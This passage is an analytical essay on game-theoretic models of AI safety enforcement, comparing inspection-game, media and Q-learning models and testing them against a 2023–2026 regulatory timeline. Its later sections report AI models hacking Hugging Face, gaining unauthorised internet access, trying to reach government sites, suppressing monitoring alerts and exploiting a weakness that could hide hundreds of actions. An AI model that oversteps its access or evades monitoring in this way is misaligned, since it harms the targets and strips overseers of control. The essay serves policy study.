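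The cycle also depends on imitation. Bashir and colleagues repeated the game with 100 users and 100 developers that use Q-learning, in which each player learns from its own results. A player estimates what each strategy earns and moves the estimate 5 per cent of the way towards the latest payoff. It chooses at random 1 per cent of the time and otherwise picks the strategy with the highest estimate.

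All these simulations settled down. Developers mostly stayed safe at a checking cost of 1, at which the imitation model collapsed, and became unsafe when the cost reached 2. Safety was more robust when users and developers experimented more. When 10 per cent of choices were random, 56 per cent of developers were still safe at a cost of 2. Random choices kept some users checking, much as a low level of violation kept punishers active in the compulsory public goods game. Faster learning made safety less robust, because users gave up checking sooner.

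### Users who rely on the media

The clearest cycle comes from Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* Their model has no fines, so an unsafe developer loses money only if users hear about the problem and stay away.

Developers choose whether to make a safe product. Users can always adopt the product, never adopt it, or follow the recommendation of reliable or unreliable media. Reliable media investigate developers and are right 90 per cent of the time, but using them lowers the user's payoff by 0.05. Unreliable media do not lower the payoff, but are no more accurate than a coin toss. The media do not change their behaviour.

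A safe product is worth 0.4 to a user who adopts it, and an unsafe one costs the user 0.8. Each adoption earns the developer 0.4, and safety costs the developer 0.2. The average payoffs are:

| User's strategy | User, safe developer | Developer, safe | User, unsafe developer | Developer, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopts | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.80 | 0.40 |
| Follows reliable media | 0.31 | 0.16 | −0.13 | 0.04 |
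| Follows unreliable media | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Never adopts | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

#### How the cycle works

If most users follow reliable media, safe developers earn 0.16 and unsafe ones 0.04, so developers become safe. Users then get more from adopting every product without checking it (0.40) than from following reliable media (0.31), because following the media costs money and the media sometimes reject a safe product. As blind adoption spreads, unsafe developers earn 0.40 and safe ones 0.20, so safety declines. Blind adopters now lose 0.80 on each unsafe product, so users return to reliable media and the cycle starts again.

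The turning points follow from the table. Developers do better with safe products only if more than 62.5 per cent of all users follow reliable media. The other users don't affect this threshold, because they adopt safe and unsafe products equally often. Users do better by following reliable media than by adopting blindly if fewer than about 88 per cent of developers are safe.

Once the other two user strategies have almost disappeared, the populations follow closed orbits around these two values. On average, 88 per cent of developers are safe. If the cost of safety fell from 0.2 to 0.1, the average share of readers would drop from 62.5 to 31 per cent, but the average share of safe developers would stay at 88 per cent. If reliable media were free, that share would rise to about 95 per cent. As in the inspection game, the long-run violation rate depends on the payoffs of those who check.

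#### Why the starting point matters

The model has a second outcome, in which no developer is safe and no user adopts. Following reliable media is better than never adopting only if more than about 30 per cent of developers are safe. Below that level, the media's occasional mistakes and the price of reading them outweigh the benefit, so users stop adopting AI products. A developer that invested in safety would then lose 0.2 and gain no customers.

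Correia da Fonseca and colleagues show two runs with the same payoffs. The populations oscillate when 50 per cent of developers are safe at the start, but adoption and safety both collapse when 45 per cent are.

In both runs, the share of safe developers falls at first because too few users follow reliable media. It recovers only if enough users switch before it falls below the 30 per cent threshold. With the ordinary replicator equation and equal initial shares of the four user strategies, the share falls from 50 to about 33 per cent and then recovers. When it starts at 45 per cent, it drops below 30 per cent while only about half of users follow reliable media, and it keeps falling.

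In a separate scan, Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried 1,172,286 starting states, and 38.6 per cent ended in universal defection. The scan used different payoffs from the two runs, setting both the cost of safety and the price of reliable media to 0.1. Nobody knows which starting states are likely in practice, so the percentage is not a probability of collapse.

The cooperation rate averaged 0.54 across all starting states. This rate is the mean of the share of developers that are safe and the share of encounters in which users adopt. Collapsed populations contribute almost nothing to the average, so the others must average about 0.88, which means safety and adoption were high for most of the cycle.

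#### An extra factor in the equation

The replicator equation in the paper differs from the usual one. For each of three user strategies, it reads:

dx_i/dt = x_i (1 − x_i)(π_i − π̄)

The usual equation has no factor (1 − x_i). That factor belongs in the version for two strategies, where the bracket is the difference between their payoffs. Here the bracket already compares a strategy's payoff with the average, so the factor slows down common strategies for no reason. The equation for developers has the same problem.

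The change also distorts the share of blind adopters, which is what remains after the other three strategies. In the printed version, unlike the usual one, blind adopters could appear when there was nobody to copy, or their share could become negative.

With the ordinary equation, the model still cycles in closed orbits, and the starts at 50 and 45 per cent still lead to different outcomes. The figure of 38.6 per cent is less certain. If the scan used the printed equation, the correction could change the figure, because the boundary between the two outcomes depends on how quickly each strategy spreads.

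#### Do the agent-based runs support the cycle?

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also simulated 100 individual users and 50 individual developers. In place of the replicator equation, a player compares its payoff with another player's, and is more likely to copy that player's strategy the more the other's payoff exceeds its own. Occasionally, a player tries another strategy at random.

These runs oscillate in the same order, from readers of reliable media to blind adopters to unsafe developers. They are evidence that the cycle does not depend on the extra factor, but they are not a separate test of the theory because they use the same payoffs and also assume imitation.

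Chance probably has a large influence on the swings. Under the paper's copying formula, a player whose average payoff is 0.2 higher gets copied 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent when payoffs are equal. With only 50 developers, random copying could keep the swings going or change their size. The paper shows one typical run of the cycle over 100 generations. It does not count net rotations, which Xu and colleagues did with laboratory data.

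Populations can recover from collapse in the agent-based simulations, but not in the equations. In 100 simulations that started with no safe developers and no adopters, the populations consistently escaped and reached high levels of cooperation. Players who experiment can bring back strategies that have disappeared. These simulations used a lower safety cost (0.1) than the run that collapsed, so they don't show that escape would be as easy with that run's payoffs. They suggest, however, that collapse is permanent only if players never experiment.

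### Media that gain from being right

The media in that model always investigate. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) lets media commentators choose whether to investigate, which adds a fourth population to users, developers and regulators. Commentators can investigate either developers or regulators, and they gain reputation for correct recommendations and lose it for wrong ones.

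In one example, investigating lowers a commentator's payoff by 0.5. A correct recommendation raises the payoff by 1, a wrong one lowers it by 1, and a commentator who does not investigate is wrong half of the time. As long as users listen, investigating therefore raises the expected payoff from recommendations by 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 1, twice the 0.5 lost by investigating.

Commentators get the same benefit from confirming that a product is safe as from exposing a dangerous one, so they don't lose interest when violations become rare. In the plotted runs, all four populations settle down rather than cycle. If an investigation costs 5, however, it is worthwhile only if a correct recommendation is worth more than 9.

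Balabanova and colleagues find that when commentators investigate developers, users learn which products are safe, and trust and safe development can last without enforcement by a regulator. When commentators investigate regulators instead, full cooperation by all four groups is stable if each regulator also earns more from adoption than it spends on enforcement and the fine exceeds the cost of safety.

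If unsafe products harm users, the outcome can still depend on the starting point, because the model has a second stable state. In that state nobody adopts the products, investigates them, enforces the rules or invests in safety, since commentators gain nothing when users ignore them. The model also assumes that audiences reward accuracy. Media that earned more from alarming stories than from correct ones would have the same incentive as an auditor whose income comes from bounties.

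### Language models as players

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play the user, developer and regulator. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large, both several generations old by 2026. In each game, copies of a single model played all the roles. The copies received a description of Alalawi and colleagues' payoffs and chose without communicating. Some games lasted one round and others ten.

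The language models generally showed less trust and more defection than the evolutionary model. When trust did not depend on the regulator's reputation, GPT-4o agents playing users mostly refused to adopt. GPT-4o agents playing regulators enforced more often when the reward for catching unsafe developers was higher. They also enforced more often when a larger share of developers was unsafe, which is one of the two responses an inspection cycle requires.

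The two models responded differently to reputations. In one-round games, conditional trust led to more adoption, enforcement and safety with GPT-4o, but trust stayed low with Mistral Large. Overall, Buscemi and colleagues conclude that conditional trust tends to encourage defection, whereas Alalawi and colleagues found the opposite when enforcement was cheap.

These experiments provide little evidence about cycles. A one-round game can't show how behaviour changes over time, and ten rounds is shorter than a cycle in any of Xu and colleagues' laboratory games. Balabanova and colleagues' games with language models also lasted one round.

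There is also no population in which successful strategies could spread by imitation. The differences between GPT-4o and Mistral Large suggest that the results depend heavily on how a model was trained, so the results are weak evidence about how companies or agencies would behave.

### Weak rules that reduce safety without a cycle

A rule can also fail without causing oscillation. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a sequence of decisions in which a regulator sets a minimum level of safety, one company builds a general-purpose AI system, and a second company adapts it for a particular use.

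A weak standard that applies only to the second company can make the final product less safe than it would be with no rule. The first company can do less because it knows the second must make up any shortfall. If the required minimum is lower than the level the two would have reached on their own, safety can fall to that minimum. Stronger standards that apply to both companies can make the product safer and leave both better off.

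Each company decides once and anticipates what the other will do, so there is no imitation and no cycle. If safety declined after such a rule, nothing in this model would restore it, so a regulator who waited for it to recover, as it would in the inspection game, would see no recovery.

### The models compared

| Who checks, and what they gain | Model | Method | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
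| Regulators with a reward for catching unsafe developers | Alalawi and colleagues | Replicator equations | Closed orbits or a collapse of trust, depending on the start |
| Regulators whose income depends on their reputation | Alalawi and colleagues | Replicator equations and finite populations | Stable safety if enforcement is cheap; a cycle is possible if it is expensive |
| Auditors with a bounty for each unsafe company | Bova and colleagues | Finite populations with rare mutations | Superficial audits and unsafe companies |
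| Auditors who lose their payment if they miss an unsafe company | Bova and colleagues | Finite populations with rare mutations | Mostly thorough audits where risks are high, with relapses |
| Users who avoid unsafe products by checking | Bashir and colleagues | Replicator equations | With weak penalties, a cycle at moderate checking costs and collapse at high ones |
| The same users, learning from their own results | Bashir and colleagues | Q-learning | A stable state that becomes less safe as checking costs rise |
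| Users who pay for media reports | Correia da Fonseca and colleagues | Replicator equations and agent-based runs | In the equations, a cycle or collapse, depending on the start; cycles in the agent-based runs |
| Commentators who gain from correct reports | Balabanova and colleagues | Replicator equations and finite populations | Stable states in the plotted runs |
| Language models in the role of regulators | Buscemi and colleagues | Games of one or ten rounds | Too short to reveal a cycle |
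| A regulator that sets a minimum standard once | Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari | Sequential decisions | No cycle; a weak standard can reduce safety |

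## Do AI developers and regulators meet the conditions for cycles?

AI developers and regulators meet only some of the conditions for cycles. A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, the same few authorities deal with them repeatedly, and both the rules and the technology change quickly. Enforcement increased sharply after a serious incident in July 2026. A cycle would also require enforcement to relax because violations had become rare, and this did not happen between 2023 and December 2026.

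### The rules and their penalties

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, as Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. A violation can cost up to $1 million. Developers write these frameworks themselves, so California enforces each company's own promises instead of a common standard.

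New York has also passed a law with safety and transparency requirements for the most advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's April 2026 article *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

In the European Union, providers of general-purpose AI models have had legal duties since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, test models, order changes and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can also restrict access to the European market, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

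In the inspection game, a penalty deters only if it exceeds the gain from a violation. A large developer could easily gain more than $1 million by releasing a model a week early, so California's penalty may be too small to deter even a violation that is certain to be detected. The European maximum is much more likely to deter.

Governments have also loosened or delayed some rules. EU legislators postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that called for a light national standard in place of separate state laws.

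### Enforcement and voluntary restraint

An enforcement act is a step a public authority takes under its legal powers, such as an investigation, a subpoena or a lawsuit. A company's pause in its own training doesn't count, because the company can resume whenever it likes. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026 and restarted after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public learned of the restart three weeks later.

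The White House accord of 29 September 2026 was also voluntary. The companies promised to set up safety systems against major risks such as cyberattacks, but the meeting led to no steps towards new regulation, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The table therefore lists the accord as developers' conduct.

| Date | Rules | Enforcement acts | Developers' conduct |
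|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | | US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) questions OpenAI about security and personal data | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework, an internal safety policy |
| 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | FTC examines partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers | Safety researchers leave OpenAI and criticise its priorities |
| 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin; California enacts SB 53; Trump signs order against strict state rules | | OpenAI revises its Preparedness Framework |
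| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | EU and California each open an investigation into sexual images made with the chatbot Grok | |
| February 2026 | | | Anthropic drops a pledge to pause development if safeguards are inadequate |
| May 2026 | | | OpenAI publishes the framework that SB 53 requires |
| June 2026 | | Florida sues OpenAI | |
| July 2026 | EU postpones duties for high-risk systems | | OpenAI discloses that its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face |
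| August 2026 | EU enforcement powers begin | EU sends its first information requests; California investigates the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training; OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 |
| September 2026 | | Florida seeks an injunction against OpenAI; FTC confirms an investigation; California subpoenas OpenAI | An OpenAI model gains limited internet access, and OpenAI pauses training; companies sign the White House accord |
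| October 2026 | | FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic; eight states sue OpenAI | OpenAI resumes training; Anthropic's models try to access government sites |
| November 2026 | | California sues OpenAI; EU sends OpenAI and Anthropic further questions | OpenAI reports that more capable models are harder to supervise |
| December 2026 | EU ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content begins | | |

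Two entries are based on press reports from earlier in the year. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that Anthropic changed its policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* covers OpenAI's two-week pause in August. Anthropic disclosed its own pause in a post that month, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

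### A full turn, one response or a trend?

The table lists three enforcement acts from the first seven months of 2026 and nine from the next four. This pattern looks like the crackdown in the inspection game, but the July attack explains only part of the increase.

Legislators had set the start date of the EU's powers long before the attack. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that many of the first information requests concerned copyright and training data. It dates the requests to 29 August, whereas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The FTC had taken early steps before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that states had also sued OpenAI over a different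 problem, alleging that its chatbot harms children and gives dangerous medical advice.

California's actions are the clearest response to the attack. The state opened an investigation in August, served a subpoena at the end of September and sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from those practices. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

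The record therefore shows a response to shocks on top of a longer increase in legal powers. It does not show a full cycle, in which violations would also fall, authorities would relax because they found little, and violations would return. The loosening before July did not follow from a long run of inspections that found nothing, since Anthropic's revision refers to competitors and the executive order refers to the cost of regulation.

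Nobody knows whether violations have risen or fallen. None of the nine acts is a penalty or a judgment, and *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) notes that as of 1 October the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation. Reported incidents are a poor substitute for a count of violations. OpenAI began a broad review of its models' activity after July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026). That review would have brought more incidents to light even if the models' behaviour had not changed.

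The record is also short. By December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for less than a year and the Commission's powers for four months. If cycles take several years, one could still be in its first phase.

### A handful of developers

The replicator equation describes large populations in which strategies spread by imitation, but only a handful of laboratories compete at the frontier of AI (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, 2026).

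With so few companies, chance alone can make violations rise and fall. Suppose there are five developers, and each has a 20 per cent probability of breaking a rule in any year, whatever the others or the inspectors do. No developer would break the rule in about 33 per cent of years, and at least two would in about 26 per cent. The yearly violation rate would often move between 0 and 40 per cent even with no cycle. With 1,000 firms, the rate would almost always stay within 4 percentage points of 20 per cent.

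A regulator can also track five developers individually and respond to each one's record. In Scholz's model, this leads to stable compliance. California's lawsuit and the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic fit this individual approach better than a model in which inspectors react to an industry-wide average.

The models may still apply in part because AI developers pay close attention to one another. Barkett and colleagues argue that industry practice becomes the baseline where no mature standard exists. Under Anthropic's revised policy, whether the company pauses depends on its lead over competitors. If restraint puts a developer at a greater disadvantage as rivals abandon it, swings in the inspection game grow. A small number of players does not rule out cycles, since groups with four players on each side cycled in the predicted direction in laboratory experiments. But those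 groups had 200 rounds with fixed payoffs, which AI developers will not have.

Simpler rules apply to many more companies. The Commission sent requests about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies, and over 180 organisations have signed the EU's code on labelling AI-generated content. Imitation is therefore more likely to produce cycles in labelling and documentation than in the safety testing of the few most advanced models.

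### Regulators that can plan ahead

Inspectors in the basic game react to current payoffs, but a public authority can consider how today's decisions will affect developers in later years. A policy lead at the research organisation SaferAI made this argument before the EU's enforcement powers took effect. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes her prediction that the first three to six months of enforcement would set the tone for years. She wanted the Commission to focus on the few most capable developers and not wait for a major incident.

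The Commission has the tools for such a strategy. It can start by asking questions, then test a model itself, and finally impose fines or remove the model from the market. A company that cooperates early can avoid the later steps, which gives it a reason to comply even when the industry looks safe. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts also assists the Commission, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

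It is less certain that the Commission can keep up the pressure. It told Soares it intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened consequences. A regulator may avoid early penalties that could start a trade dispute, even if it understands their value.

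Enforcement in the United States is even less like the work of a single planner. The FTC, California and Florida act separately, and a state attorney general usually responds to complaints and incidents instead of inspecting companies on a schedule, so it is hard to define an inspection rate. The overlap could weaken a cycle, because one authority can keep enforcing when another relaxes. But each authority might also wait for the others to pay for expensive technical work, which is the second-order free-rider problem again.

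Planning ahead does not necessarily end cycles, however. In Dilmé and Garrett's model, fully rational players still alternate between deterrence and renewed violations if restarting inspections is expensive. An authority that lost its AI specialists during a few quiet years would face this expense. Permanent staff and a budget that does not depend on the number of violations found would therefore do more to counter these cycles than foresight alone.

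### Violations that inspectors may miss

Inspectors in the basic game discover every violation they look for. Those who examine an AI developer may not, and the earlier example shows how much this matters. The payoffs are again a gain of 4, a penalty of 10, an inspection cost of 1 and a reward of 5. If q is the probability that an inspection reveals a violation, the equilibrium inspection rate is 4/(10q) and the equilibrium violation rate is 1/(5q):

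| Probability of detection | Violation rate | Inspection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 40% |
| 80% | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 40% | 80% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% |

As detection gets worse, both rates increase. When the detection probability is below 40 per cent, firms do better by violating even if inspectors visit every firm, and the cycle ends with all of them violating. With these payoffs, inspectors keep visiting because they still find enough violators to cover their costs. Someone who counted only inspections might mistake this for strong enforcement.

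AI developers may be moving in this direction. In October, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. In November, it said that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. In a separate review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

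Authorities also depend heavily on what companies tell them. A member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of the July attack from a company's blog post, 高 (2026) reports in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). California says it does not know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not answered detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

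But outsiders can easily check some duties. In its framework, OpenAI promises to assign each new model a risk level in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, looked for these levels in the documents for three releases between June and September 2026 and did not find them. This check required no access to OpenAI's computers. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations of SB 53, while OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. The EU has also set up a channel for whistleblowers, who may know about violations that don't appear in any document.

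Companies may comply differently depending on what outsiders can see. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that firms learn to satisfy the categories in a rule while the underlying harm continues or moves elsewhere. A developer could publish every risk level on time and still monitor its models badly. Recorded violations would then fall, and an authority might relax enforcement even though only the paperwork had improved.

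### Rules and models that change too quickly

A cycle repeats only if the payoffs stay roughly the same for long enough. OpenAI published its framework for SB 53 in May 2026 and released models in June, July and September. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law in August, eight months after it took effect. What an inspector learns from one model may be out of date by the next lawsuit.

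Barkett and colleagues argue that the expertise needed to assess advanced AI builds up inside the companies that develop it, so outsiders fall further behind each year. If so, each useful inspection will cost more over time, which in the inspection game raises the average violation rate. Violations might still rise and fall around that increasing average, but a long increase could be mistaken for the first half of a cycle.

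The basic duties have changed less than the technology, which supports applying the game-theoretic models. SB 53 requires companies to follow their own published frameworks whatever their next AI model can do, and missing documents are as easy to notice for a new AI model as for an old one. Authorities can also act within months, as California did between July and November. Cycles are therefore more plausible for duties that are stable and easy to check. The duty to follow a framework under SB 53 only partly fits that description, because a company can turn a violation into compliance by rewriting its framework, which lowers the violation rate without any change in behaviour.

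### Leaving the jurisdiction

Developers might respond to stricter enforcement by moving. Paz expects firms to shift activities across organisational and national borders when a rule becomes expensive. Such moves would remove violations from one authority's records without improving safety.

Moving also differs from staying out of the public goods game, because non-participants take no share of the benefit. An AI developer that moves still competes with those that stay, and its models can still attack companies in the country it left. It is therefore like a defector that the punishers can't reach, and its move doesn't bring contributors back the way non-participation does.

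A developer's threat to move is fairly weak. EU rules cover foreign providers if they offer AI systems in Europe or if organisations there use the output, so a developer that moved its headquarters would still have to give up European customers to escape them. Moving from California to Florida would not avoid enforcement either. Florida sued OpenAI before California did and, as *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) describes, has asked a court to stop the company from building new models without independent guardrails.

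Companies may find it easier to change which government makes the rules than to move. A federal law that overrode state laws would end California's enforcement of SB 53. California's attorney general has opposed three federal attempts to prevent state regulation, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). If one succeeded, enforcement could drop suddenly while violations were common, which the inspection game does not predict.

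### Harm that prevents a recovery

In the models, a phase with many violations doesn't remove the players or change their payoffs, so compliance can return. But Barkett and colleagues warn that a large enough AI failure might be impossible to recover from, or too hard to understand for anyone to learn from.

Even a small risk of such a disaster accumulates over repeated cycles. If each phase of neglect carried a 5 per cent risk of irreversible harm, the chance of avoiding that harm would be about 60 per cent over ten cycles and about 8 per cent over 50. The 5 per cent figure is only an illustration, but the same calculation applies to any constant risk. A regulator should therefore aim for more than a low average violation rate, because a single peak in violations could cause irreversible harm.

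Less dramatic changes can also be permanent. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) expect small changes in incentives or regulation to have large effects that depend on the order of events. If a company became dominant during a phase of weak enforcement, stricter rules in the next phase might not restore competition.

The incidents so far have been small enough to recover from. The attack on Hugging Face led to public reports, investigations and tighter controls at OpenAI, which called the attack a "warning shot". Failures of this size could prompt authorities to act before something worse happens, as violations do in the inspection game. This works only if the first serious failures are small and visible, which the models do not guarantee.

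### Gradual drift

Barkett and colleagues explain the loss of caution without a strategic game. They apply the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation departs from a safety standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure gradually becomes normal. Vaughan developed the idea from the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had documented erosion of the booster rockets' seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve.

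They identify four causes:

- Pressure to deliver puts the burden of proof on those who urge caution.
- Earlier successes look like evidence of safety.
- Divisions between departments keep warnings from people who could act on them.
- Outside overseers become less independent.

In this account, as in the inspection game, quiet periods reduce vigilance. But firms in the game knowingly break a rule because they gain from it, whereas people in a drifting organisation believe they are acting safely and may follow every procedure. The recorded violation rate could therefore stay at zero while the risk grows. Nothing in the drift process restores standards, so they would keep falling until a disaster or an outside intervention stopped the decline.

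The evidence for drift in AI companies is suggestive at best. Barkett and colleagues chose three famous disasters as case studies, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and acknowledged that such cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar patterns in several industries, but the review covered research that had already applied the concept of drift, so it was likely to find drift.

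One proposed test is useful for telling learning from drift. Companies that are learning should revise their safety policies after new information about safety, whereas drifting standards should lead to revisions after moves by competitors. Anthropic's February revision looks like drift, because it ties pauses to the company's lead. OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53 looks like learning, because it came after the July attack. Two examples cannot settle the question, and the second concerns a law instead of the company's own policy. Researchers would have to classify many revisions by several companies, ideally without knowing which events came before them.

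### Capture and politics

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Before the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing employees did much of the US aviation regulator's certification work, and the regulator's managers overruled their own engineers. AI rules also leave room for capture. Under SB 53, companies write their own frameworks. In the EU, the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, according to an open letter that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

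Capture predicts weak enforcement even when violations are common, which does not fit the second half of 2026 well. California sued one of the largest AI companies even though the industry attracted $366 billion in venture capital to the state in 2026 and helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus. The FTC also issued subpoenas, although Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* notes that the agency's chair sits on a White House task force that seems more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation. Capture could still influence how these cases end. A quiet settlement that left OpenAI's practices unchanged would be evidence for it, as would amendments to SB 53 that mainly burdened smaller rivals.

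Politics is a third possible explanation. The FTC questioned OpenAI in 2023 under President Biden, and the Trump administration took a largely hands-off approach. In November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. If elections drive enforcement, enforcement should change with the government even when violations stay the same, and differ between places that face the same incidents.

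The record only partly supports this. A Republican attorney general in Florida and a Democratic one in California both went to court against OpenAI, and the FTC moved from early steps to subpoenas under the same president. Incidents evidently mattered too. They may even affect enforcement through politics, if voters alarmed by AI failures elect people who promise enforcement and lose interest once the failures stop. That could produce a cycle, but its timing would depend on elections and public attention rather than on what inspectors find. The EU and the United States have faced many of the same incidents under very different governments, so comparing their enforcement over the next few years could show how much of it follows politics and how much follows violations.
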